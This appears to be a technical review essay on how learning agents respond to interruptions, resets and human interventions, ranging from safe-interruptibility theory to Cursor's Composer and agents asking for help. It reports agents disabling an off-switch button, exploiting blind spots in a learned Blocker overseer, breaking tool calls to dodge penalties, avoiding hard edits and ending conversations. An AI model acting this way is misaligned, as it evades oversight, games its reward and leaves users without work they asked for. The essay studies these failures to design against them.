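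Riedl and Harrison's solution keeps the agent from detecting the interruption. When the human presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation, where it keeps working and earning reward. After the interruption, a copy of the agent that no longer learns takes the real robot back to a state with the highest reward seen so far. The learning agent then returns to the real world. With this method the agent again scored 9,967, even though the robot spent 263 steps away from the blue cell.

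When the researchers returned the agent to the real world immediately, it scored 9,758. It did not disable the button in the original layout, but it did every time after they moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for being off the blue cell.

Riedl and Harrison warn that an agent may also learn to get itself interrupted if the interruption moves it into a simulation where the task is easier. There is a smaller gain if the learning agent is in a poor state just before it returns to the real world and in a good one just after. Riedl and Harrison argue that this smaller gain would not make up for the trip to the button if the button is far enough away. But a button close to the agent and far from the goal could still be worth the trip.

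An override can also change the agent itself. The memory in Conrad and colleagues' aircraft policy keeps updating during an override, using observations from manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. Afterwards, the memory contained less usable information about the task and the aircraft was more likely to collide. Their best design, which takes account of whether an override is under way, reduced collisions after overrides by 74%. The theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about the current state, so it doesn't cover policies that rely on memory.

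### Learning from other agents' interruptions

An agent can also respond to interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. If Adam's braking helped Bob's car, for example by opening a gap for it to merge into, the same learning process could teach Bob's car to make him brake.

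With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so it is often unclear. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect how they update their values after a given action. Q-learning meets this requirement if each agent observes everyone's actions.

Agents that observe only their own actions can fail to ignore interruptions. In one game, two agents earn 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. If the first agent chooses 0, its chance of a match is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the chance that the second agent explores and θ is the chance that it is interrupted. With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. The first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the difference, so it learns as if the game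 had changed.

El Mhamdi and colleagues keep interruptions from affecting what agents learn by telling every agent when an interruption has happened and deleting those steps from the data. This works because, in their model, an interruption affects which action an agent takes but not what follows from that action. When that assumption fails, deleting steps can mislead the agent. For example, if people interrupt a robot only after it enters a certain room, removing those steps makes the room look unreachable.

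### Why off-policy robot arms still overvalue mistakes

An operator who steers a robot arm with a 3D mouse is overriding its actions, because the robot could make the same movements itself. In the earlier example, a mistake followed by a three-step rescue had a return of 0.73, and the correct route had a return of 0.59. Q-learning would also value the mistake at 0.73, because it values the position after the mistake by the best actions available there. This value is correct for a robot that has learned the rescue movements, since the mistake is then the start of a faster route.

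An agent that uses a simple table of values learns to perform the rescue as it learns the rescue's value, because it picks the action with the highest estimate. A robot arm has a separate actor that must learn precise movements from a few hours of data. Its critic can learn that a position is recoverable long before its actor can recover from it. With unlimited experience the actor could learn to recover too, but in practice training may end first, or the actor may start to favour the mistake.

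Neural networks add to the problem because they can spread high estimates between similar actions, as in HIL-SERL. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may also overfit the states that interruptions push an agent into. They suggest training more often on data from agents that have gone a long time without interruption.

The theorem also assumes that an interruption doesn't change the reward for an action. Off-policy learners respond to interventions if designers add a penalty or bonus for them. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the lander that Pronovost and colleagues describe learned to stay off the ground. A bonus would teach an agent to seek interventions instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 collected every ten steps is worth about 1.05 if it continues forever, more than a single reward of 1 for finishing the task. The separate task critic in *Q-OIL* prevents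 this build-up.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that even when interventions are penalised, a learner can end up with a higher intervention rate than the policy it started from if it also gets too large a bonus for varied behaviour. That bonus rewards randomness, so the increase is not a sign that the agent values interventions.

More experience doesn't teach a Q-learner to ignore interventions that change the robot's surroundings. If an operator puts a dropped part back in the gripper, which the robot could not have done itself, Q-learning values dropping the part by the state the operator leaves behind. That value is accurate as long as the operator keeps helping. Similarly, even a perfect Q-learner will seek a reset if the starting state is worth enough more than the robot's current one.

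## Game players that use death and reset as a shortcut

In many video games, dying sends the player back to an earlier point, and a learning agent can get more reward by dying than by playing on. An agent trained on the Atari game Road Runner learned to die on the first level so it could score there again. Language models playing Pokémon in 2025 let their whole team faint to get moved elsewhere, but they planned this during a single run and did not learn it from reward. Researchers have only predicted a third behaviour, an endless loop of deliberate restarts, and they designed their agent to prevent it.

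These resets all follow fixed game rules and involve no overseer, but similar incentives can arise when a person resets a robot. A reset can benefit an agent by sparing it further penalties or by returning it to a place where reward is easy to get.

### Ending an episode to avoid further costs

Designers often penalize an agent slightly at every step so that it hurries. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and the agent is 20 steps from a prize of 10. Ignoring discounting, continuing to the prize is worth 10 − 20 = −10. If falling over ends the episode immediately, with no more penalties or rewards, it is worth 0 and is the better choice.

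*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this shortcut in a simulated pendulum. When each step carries a penalty and the episode can end early, there is a false optimum where the pendulum moves to end the episode and avoid further penalties.

*DERAIL* (2020) includes two tasks that test learning methods for this bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. If the limit is ten steps, the best return is 10 in the first task, from staying to the end, and −1 in the second, from leaving at once. A method biased toward early endings does well on the second task and badly on the first.

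Such a bias can come from a programming error. *DERAIL* warns that many implementations of imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations, wrongly assign a value of zero to final states. If the learned rewards are negative everywhere else, the agent ends its episodes early regardless of what the demonstrator was trying to do. The agent can then appear skilled on any task where the goal is to finish quickly.

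When the ordinary rewards are positive, an early ending has the opposite effect. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to move and ends the episode when a character's torso or head touches the ground. The character gets no reward for the rest of the episode, which discourages falling. Ending the episode early also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

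The two common ways to stop an agent from ending episodes to avoid negative rewards are a penalty for ending early and a bonus for every step the agent stays in the episode, often called an alive bonus. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 10. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 per step, because 20 × (0.5 − 1) + 10 = 0. The constant that Hamilton and colleagues added to their pendulum reward works as an alive bonus.

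The penalty or bonus needed depends on how far the agent is from the prize. At 100 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 90, or the bonus would have to exceed 0.9. But too large a bonus rewards the agent for avoiding the prize. With a bonus of 2, it gains a net 1 on every step, so in a 200-step episode it would earn 200 by avoiding the prize and only 30 by going straight to it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot, which was trained to hop without discounting later rewards and learned to stay in place and collect its alive bonus.

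### Restarting to collect the same reward again

An agent can also gain from dying if its return continues into the next game. Suppose it can earn 1 in the first ten steps, die, and start again. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth

0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … ≈ 9.5

which is more than a reward of 5 that the agent can collect only once, further into the game.

The loop is less attractive if the larger reward also comes back after each restart. If that reward is 20 steps beyond the first, an agent that collects both and then restarts has a return of about 17.7. The incentive to restart depends on how quickly the agent earns reward in each part of the game, so an agent that plays the opening well and the next part badly has more reason to keep restarting.

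Burda, Edwards and colleagues predicted the loop in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), when deciding how to combine two kinds of reward. Their agent earns points from the game and a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. To calculate the bonus, they train one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction is poor for screens unlike those the agent has seen, so the error measures how new a screen is.

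"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" argues that the return from the curiosity bonus should continue past "game over". Its example is a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If death reduced all future reward to zero, the agent might be too cautious to try. The real setback for a curious player is having to replay the familiar opening.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" warns that if points counted across games, as the curiosity bonus does, an agent could find a reward near the start, deliberately get a game over, and repeat this endlessly. The curiosity bonus is harder to exploit this way because it shrinks as the opening becomes familiar, whereas the game gives the same points every time.

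Their solution is to estimate the two returns separately and add them:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E is the value of future points up to the end of the game. V_I is the value of future curiosity bonuses and continues into the next game. In the example, ending the return at death reduces the value of the loop from 9.5 to about 0.90, the discounted value of a single reward. A reward of 5 is then worth more than the loop if the agent can reach it within about 170 steps.

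In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are far apart, agents trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms when the curiosity bonus continued across games. So did agents that also earned points, although their average scores were similar either way. The final method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. In these comparisons, Burda and colleagues did not count points from later games toward the return, so they did not test whether an agent would learn the restart loop.

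The researchers did see behaviour that could be mistaken for seeking death. Once their agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or moved between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such situations stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach. If so, the danger itself attracts the agent, and a reset would interrupt this activity.

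Agents can learn to avoid death even when the return continues past it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone and gave them no signal that an episode had ended. Dying was just another transition, and the agents learned to avoid it because it took them back to a part of the game they could already predict. In Breakout, for example, losing all its lives returns the agent to a familiar wall of bricks. In the break-even condition, V(s′) is the value of the starting state, which is low for a curious agent but can be high for one that collects points.

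### Dying on the first level of Road Runner

In Road Runner, agents learned to die for reward. The player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed. If it dies at the right moment on the first level, it repeats part of that level. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that agents earn more this way than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. They call this the Score Exploit and note that earlier researchers had seen it.

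Saunders and colleagues used Road Runner to test whether human oversight could prevent an agent from ever making certain mistakes, including losing a life on the first level. Their method has three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent is about to make a forbidden move, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
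2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaces the person and oversees the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

The agent died rarely at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker prevented the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because this position looked different from those in its training data.

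The agent's scores help distinguish the Score Exploit from ordinary failure. Deaths had also spiked a few times earlier, but the agent's reward fell each time, so Saunders and colleagues do not count those spikes as the exploit.

This agent was seeking a reset, not an intervention by its overseer. Each time the Blocker acted, the agent received a penalty and lost its chance to repeat the level. When the Blocker missed a fatal move, the agent received no penalty and got the extra points, so training rewarded it for finding the Blocker's mistakes.

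Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The death rate fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, compared with one every 200 for an agent without oversight, but this was still short of their goal of zero.

Once human oversight had ended, they also tried penalising deaths without blocking them. The penalty was 15,000 larger than the most their agents had scored without oversight, so an agent could never gain by dying. The agents still kept dying on the first level, and sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly.

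In the simpler game of Pong, the researchers traced a similar failure to forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game sometimes gave a forbidden move a probability as low as 10⁻⁹ and at other times as high as 0.3. It stopped attempting forbidden moves entirely only when they froze its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. A large enough penalty removes the incentive to die, but once an agent stops dying, it no longer receives the penalty and can forget to avoid it.

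Human blocking is practical only if the agent attempts forbidden moves often enough for the Blocker to learn from them. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a forbidden move, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid forbidden moves, they made up roughly one observation in 100,000. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Overseeing an agent until it reached the second level of Road Runner would also have multiplied the work.

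Treating each death as the end of an episode might have removed the exploit without any human labour. The Space Invaders agent in the same paper learned this way, but the paper does not report trying it in Road Runner, where an episode could include several deaths.

### Language models that let their team faint

In Pokémon, a player whose whole team faints "blacks out", loses half their money and reappears at a Pokémon Center, where the team can heal. In 2025, two projects had language models play early versions of the game. The models chose moves using a prompt and written notes on their progress, and the projects did not train them on points from the game.

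An Anthropic employee livestreamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. The model struggled in a cave called Mt. Moon, spending 78 hours there on its second attempt at the game, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). On the third attempt, Claude deliberately made all its Pokémon faint to escape the cave, as Engadget reported in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025).

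In *the blackout strategy*, the blogger justismills explains that Claude's strategy rested on a mistaken belief that a blackout had carried it past Mt. Moon. The game returns players to the last Pokémon Center they visited. Claude recorded the belief in its notes, and the part of the system meant to criticise its play reinforced it. *on getting unstuck* also describes Claude repeatedly knocking out its own team because it expected to reappear somewhere new.

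A reinforcement learner that made this mistake would probably correct it after a few blackouts, because value updates would lower its estimate of a blackout's value toward that of the place where it actually reappeared. Claude had no such update, so it could keep using the plan after repeated failures as long as its notes still described blackouts as a way forward.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same strategy in Pokémon Blue. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the model sometimes made its team faint instead of trying to leave an area. The report attributes this to "context poisoning", in which false information about the game enters the model's goals and summaries and takes a long time to remove. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play for such errors every 25 turns, but it sometimes contributed to the model's fixations.

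Leaving a place by unusual means can also be good play. In another run, Gemini landed on a tile of the Cycling Road that it could not walk off, because the program relaying its button presses was too slow. After four hours it escaped with Fly, a move that takes the player to any town they have already visited. A blackout could make sense in a similar position if nothing else worked, since losing half the player's money matters less than getting out of a dead end.

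These cases show what models from early 2025 did when they were stuck. Newer models need much less help. qingze's blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had completed a Pokémon game using only screenshots.

### Time limits and true endings

Many training programs also reset an agent when it runs out of time, even if the task has no natural end. Pardo and colleagues show that the value an agent learns depends on how the program records the timeout. They distinguish tasks that really end at the time limit from those where the limit is only a convenience for training.

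If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise, two situations that look identical can have different values, and the agent learns an inaccurate average. But an agent that knows the time can also learn to take risks just before the end. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot learned to throw itself forward in its last moments to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the time limit kept the fall from reducing its reward.

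If the limit is only there for training, they recommend a method called partial-episode bootstrapping. After each step, the value estimate moves toward

- r if the environment itself ended the episode, for example because the robot fell
- r + γV(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out

where s′ is the state the agent had reached just before the reset. The agent therefore values that state as if it could have carried on. It never sees a transition from there to the start of the next episode, so it can't learn to seek or avoid the reset for the sake of the starting state.

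In a test on a small grid, one goal was worth 50 and another 20. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated time-outs as endings always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. With partial-episode bootstrapping, which does not treat time-outs as endings, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit. A hopping robot trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

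The table shows the two invented examples under three ways of recording a reset. In the first example, the starting state is assumed to be 30 steps from the prize, so returning there is worth 10 − 30 = −20.

| How the program records the reset | Value after the reset | Avoiding costs (carrying on is worth −10) | Repeating a reward (carrying on is worth at most 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a true ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
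| As a move to the starting state | V(start) | −20 | 9.5 |
| As a break in the recording | V(s′), as if the agent had carried on | −10 | At most 5 |

Recording a true ending removes the restart loop but makes quitting attractive to an agent that faces only costs. In these examples, recording a move to the start removes the incentive to quit but allows the restart loop. Only the last option gives the agent nothing to gain in either case, but it doesn't suit a death that is part of the game, because an agent that has walked off a cliff should not get credit for what it could have done if it had survived.

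### When a person does the resetting

A person's decision to stop an agent can create the same incentives as a game's rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), a human operator watches an agent and may end the episode early, in which case the agent earns 0 for the remaining steps. The longer the agent spends in undesirable states, the more inclined the operator is to stop it. An agent whose rewards are all negative would therefore gain by being stopped, and it could provoke the operator gradually, so that no single action clearly caused the stop.

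When rewards are positive, recording a stop as a true ending can make an agent avoid stops too strongly. Pronovost and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned an existing policy under an expert who could trigger an emergency stop. The intervention rate fell even when they set the added reward to zero throughout, so that interventions carried no explicit penalty. But the success rate collapsed, because the policy avoided interventions even when that meant failing the task. They therefore record a stop as an interruption and still use the next state to update the critic.

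Pardo and colleagues say their method is valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, which would include a stop by a person. But the method needs reliable value estimates for the states where episodes break off. These may be hard to get if a person always stops the robot just before an accident, because the critic has no data on what would have happened next. If the critic wrongly predicts that the robot would recover, recording the stop as a break passes that error back to the actions that led to the danger. A separate penalty for the stop can counteract this.

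People can also respond to a pattern of resets in ways that a game does not. Road Runner lets an agent repeat the first level every time it dies at the right moment, whereas a person who notices that a robot keeps failing in the same way can change where it restarts or stop resetting it. But a person may also make failing more attractive by putting the robot somewhere better than its original starting position, such as right next to the part it has to pick up.

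## A coding assistant that asked questions and broke its tool calls to avoid penalties

An agent in a game can sometimes avoid further penalties by dying. Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, learned two other ways to avoid them. It broke its own tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and it asked the user questions instead of making risky edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes both behaviours and how Cursor corrected them.

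Only the questions were help requests. The broken calls brought no help, but they kept failed attempts out of the training data.

### How users' reactions become reward

Composer reads and edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project. Developers usually train such models in simulated projects, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' responses.

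In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version of its model and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep training almost fully on-policy, meaning that the data comes from the same version of the model that is being updated.

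In a comparison with live users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But both measures could also improve if a model stopped attempting difficult edits. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of making a good edit on each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it attempts them all, 60% of its edits are good on average. If it attempts only the easier ones, 90% are good, but users get 45 good edits instead of 60.

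### Broken tool calls and discarded examples

Composer has to write a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

A model can learn to break its tool calls even though nothing rewards a broken call. Such training usually compares each reward with an average, called the baseline. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely. A discarded response changes nothing, just like one that scores exactly the baseline.

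In an invented example, a success earns 1 and a failure costs 1. An attempt with a chance p of success is then worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the baseline is 0.2, training discourages attempts at any task where p is below 60% but doesn't discourage broken calls on those tasks, so broken calls make up a growing share of the model's responses. As failures disappear from the data, the average reward of the remaining examples rises. Once the baseline reaches 0.6, training favours broken calls wherever p is below 80%.

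Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example, if a broken call gets a penalty of 1, any attempt with some chance of success is better than a broken call.

Developers of reasoning models face a similar choice when an answer gets cut off at the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) tried leaving such answers out of training, because penalising them might teach the model that sound reasoning was wrong.

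The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes controlled experiments on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the researchers excluded cut-off answers from training, the remaining answers became more accurate, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this an apparent form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing the task better. When the researchers counted cut-off answers as failures, overall accuracy rose. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, accuracy was the same either way, so excluding cut-off answers brought no lasting benefit.

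The baseline example does not fully explain this result. The Skywork researchers compared each answer only with other complete answers to the same problem, so the pushes for and against finishing should roughly cancel out. The model may instead have learned to keep reasoning when it was unsure, which made its finished answers more accurate but also made more of its answers too long.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, output length also grew faster toward the limit when the researchers excluded more of the cut-off answers. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that excluding them stabilised early training, when penalties for cut-off answers added noise. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model did better and wrote more concisely when it was penalised for cut-off answers.

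Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that in small experiments the company saw no benefit from excluding overlong attempts, so it kept them in the training data. The report also describes penalties for poor tool use and monitoring for new unwanted behaviour during training.

### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

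Using the same invented rewards, an edit with probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and a question has a reward of 0. The model therefore edits only if its chance of success is above 50%. A 0.2 penalty for asking a question lowers that threshold to 40%, the point where 2p − 1 equals −0.2.

This assumes the model can judge its own chances of success. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which weighs the harm of an error against the cost of human labour, found that some language models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking a question, a model that mistakes a 30% chance for a 50% chance will edit when it should ask.

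In the example, the model would also keep making edits that are likely to succeed, so the example does not explain why the editing rate kept falling. Jackson and colleagues attribute the continued fall to a quirk in the reward that kept the incentive from reversing. A reward that penalised bad edits without rewarding good ones would have this effect. An edit with probability p of success would then be worth −(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless success is certain, so the model would do best by never editing. The post does not say whether this was the quirk.

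The post also gives no rates for either exploit and doesn't describe the changed reward in detail, so it is unclear whether Cursor penalized questions, increased the reward for good edits or did something else. The post is good evidence that Composer developed these behaviours, but it gives little information about how common they were or how well the fixes worked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results. But these two exploits depended on how Cursor processed the data. The filter removed broken tool calls regardless of what users thought of them, and the part of the reward based on edits didn't apply to replies without edits.

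Penalizing every question is also a crude fix, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one earns −1, and the user's answer would raise the model's chance of making a good edit from 45% to 90%. Editing immediately has an expected reward of −0.1. Asking first raises that to 0.8, or 0.6 after a penalty of 0.2 for the question. If the reward for the question includes the later edit, the model will still ask.

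If the reward covers only the current reply, asking the question earns −0.2, so the model edits without asking. Removing the penalty for questions would lead the model to ask this one again, but also to ask others whose answers wouldn't help. Cursor's technical report describes separate tests for how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question.

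### Agents that rely too much on the user

Other researchers have found that language-model agents ask too many questions when training rewards only the result. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find which functions in a program needed changing. They made the requests vague and let the agent question a simulated user who knew the details.

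The reward subtracts 0.1 for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one that would make the user do extra work, such as inspecting code. If all the questions are easy to answer, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05. In preliminary experiments, an agent trained without the penalties or the bonus asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. An agent trained with only the penalties asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good, and one trained with both the penalties and the bonus asked 1.10, of which 1.02 were good.

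The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions but also about 70% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues do not report task success for these three settings, so it is unclear whether the missing questions would have helped. In the main experiments, an agent trained on task success alone asked poorer questions than the agent trained with all the rewards but gained little from them, scoring 56.8 at finding the functions compared with 56.3 for the other agent.

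The agent trained with the full reward also learned when to ask questions, asking about every vague request but rarely about precise ones. The 33 programmers who tried it judged the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions, although some complained that the questions were too many or too general.

Agents can also rely on users to check their work. In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to uncover hidden information, such as the twist in a story. At each turn, an agent could investigate further or submit an answer to a simulated user for feedback.

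A fixed penalty for every submission reduced the burden on the user but could also reduce success. Yao and colleagues therefore penalise a submission only if it directly follows another, so the agent has to investigate between attempts. They also penalise failed attempts that end early because the agent spent too long reasoning. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model with and without these two penalties.

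| Task | Share of turns spent on submissions, without / with penalties | Score, without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | 38% / 21% | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| Telepathy-Gym | 53% / 19% | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Turtle-Gym | 87% / 29% | 0.08 / 0.11 |

Without the penalties, the agents submitted answers far more often but scored higher on only one of the three tasks. The experiment removed both penalties at once, so it does not show how much the rule about consecutive submissions contributed. An agent could also get around that rule by inserting a pointless investigation between two submissions.

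### Handing over and ending the conversation

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent that could answer, ask for clarification, hand over to a human or exit. The agent answered 77.6% of test requests when they rewarded it only for making supported statements, and 81.2% when the reward also covered how much of a human operator's verified information it included. They describe the first agent as more evasive, since it could avoid errors by saying less or deferring to a human. The difference is only about 18 of 500 conversations, and they don't report how much of it came from handovers.

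The final reward gives nothing for a handover or exit unless simple checks suggest it was appropriate, for example because the customer asked for a human. Even then, it gives less credit if another attempt at the same conversation produced a better-scoring answer, which helps separate necessary handovers from convenient ones. It also caps the accuracy score at 0.6 for questions that state no facts.

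The final agent answered 88.9% of the test requests. In a live trial, 80.8% of conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's previous bot. However, the agent's responses met the customer's need in only 71.5% of the offline tests, down from 89.0% before training.

Discarding training examples can also make an agent exit more often when there is no reward to exploit. Stoianov and colleagues trained another version of the agent to imitate a stronger model. When they removed the stronger model's answers that contained unsupported claims but kept its exits, the trained agent's exit rate rose from 15.2% to 22.9%, probably because exits made up a larger share of the examples it copied. Its handover rate stayed at about 11%.

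*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that learned to end conversations. Training it to attract "love" reactions from users raised the share of its messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye on every turn, even though the user kept writing.

An agent can also cause a needless handover without reinforcement learning. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a support agent that told a customer to find "run_speed_test", an internal name that did not appear in the phone's menus. The agent's stored notes from earlier tasks included an instruction to stop asking after three failed attempts and escalate or try something else. It transferred the customer to a human without checking three relevant settings, and the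 task failed. The agent caused the confusion that triggered the handover, but there is no sign that it did so to get a handover. The researchers didn't rerun the case without the instruction, so the agent might have failed anyway.

### Paying for useful questions

Language models can also ask too little. On the database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4, another model from early 2026, asked about only 23% of the missing details.

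To teach better judgement, the benchmark's developers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With those values, a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of missing details it had discovered. Training improved both its questions and its success rate, and these gains carried over between database and software tasks.

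*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply increases the log-probability that a fixed copy of a model assigns to the correct answer. A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 60% gives a reward of ln 3, about 1.10, and a reply that makes no difference gives 0. Keeping the copy fixed prevents the reward from drifting as the agent learns. But the method needs a known correct answer, which Cursor does not usually have for a live user's request.

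Rewards for information can create a new exploit. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards replies that change what the agent is likely to do next, and warns that broad questions could earn this reward by drawing out long replies. To check for this, it compares broad questions with specific ones, such as a request for an order number, and adjusts for reply length. Questions can also be an exploit when the agent needs no information. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained to imitate people's conversation added unnecessary clarifying questions because they raised its score from a small language model acting as judge, though this worked less well with a stronger judge.

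Trainers can also limit questions with a budget. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) lets an agent ask a set number of questions without penalty and rewards only the relevant ones. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often but asked more questions than they needed.

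## Help requests that carry a price

Composer learned to ask needless questions because it received no penalty for asking. A penalty on every request would discourage this, but too large a penalty would also keep a robot from asking when it needs help, such as after knocking its part off the table. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) penalize getting stuck instead. Theorists have also proved that an agent with access to a human mentor can do well even as its requests become rare. In some newer robot systems, a separate module decides when to ask, which may give the robot's policy another way to get help without a penalty.

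### A penalty for getting stuck

PAINT, the method from Xie and colleagues, is for robots that practise for long periods without resets. In PAINT, a state is irreversible if the robot cannot get from there back to where it started, for example because an object has rolled out of reach. Only a person can then fix the problem.

PAINT changes the target of the critic's backup to

- r + γQ(s′, a′) if the next state is reversible
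- (Rₘᵢₙ − ε) / (1 − γ) if it is irreversible

where Rₘᵢₙ is the lowest reward the environment can give and ε is an extra penalty. The second target is the return from earning slightly less than the worst reward forever. With γ = 0.99, Rₘᵢₙ = 0 and ε = 0.1, it is −10. Because this target is a constant, nothing that happens after the robot gets stuck can raise it, including the reset. PAINT also never stores the move from the stuck state to the starting state as a transition.

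Xie and colleagues prove that if ε is positive and the environment is deterministic, every action that leads to a reversible state has a higher value than every action that leads to an irreversible one. In the experiments, they set ε to 0 on two tasks, so getting stuck was only as bad as earning the minimum reward forever. For the other two, they list ε as −0.1, which taken literally would reward getting stuck, so they presumably meant a penalty of 0.1.

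The robot also has to recognise when it is stuck. PAINT trains a classifier on labels from the person who resets the robot. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by binary search, which takes about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 steps.

The robot requests a reset when the classifier estimates a probability below 0.5 that its state is reversible. Before making the request, it takes random actions, for 300 to 500 steps on most tasks, to collect more examples of stuck states. The rule for requesting a reset is fixed, so the policy does not learn when to ask, and asking carries no penalty.

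### Charging for the request or for the need

An invented example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Suppose a robot's starting state is worth 10 and its current state is worth 8 if it carries on. A stuck robot earns nothing until someone resets it. With a discount factor of 0.99, getting stuck and then asking for a reset is worth 0.99 × 0.99 × 10, or about 9.80. If neither step carries a penalty, the robot does better by getting stuck on purpose.

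A penalty of 2 for asking lowers that to 7.82, which is enough to deter the robot. If it gets stuck by accident, asking is worth 9.90 − 2 = 7.90, so it asks. But early in training the same robot might value its starting state at only 1. Asking would then be worth 0.99 − 2, which is negative, so the robot would do better to stay stuck than to ask.

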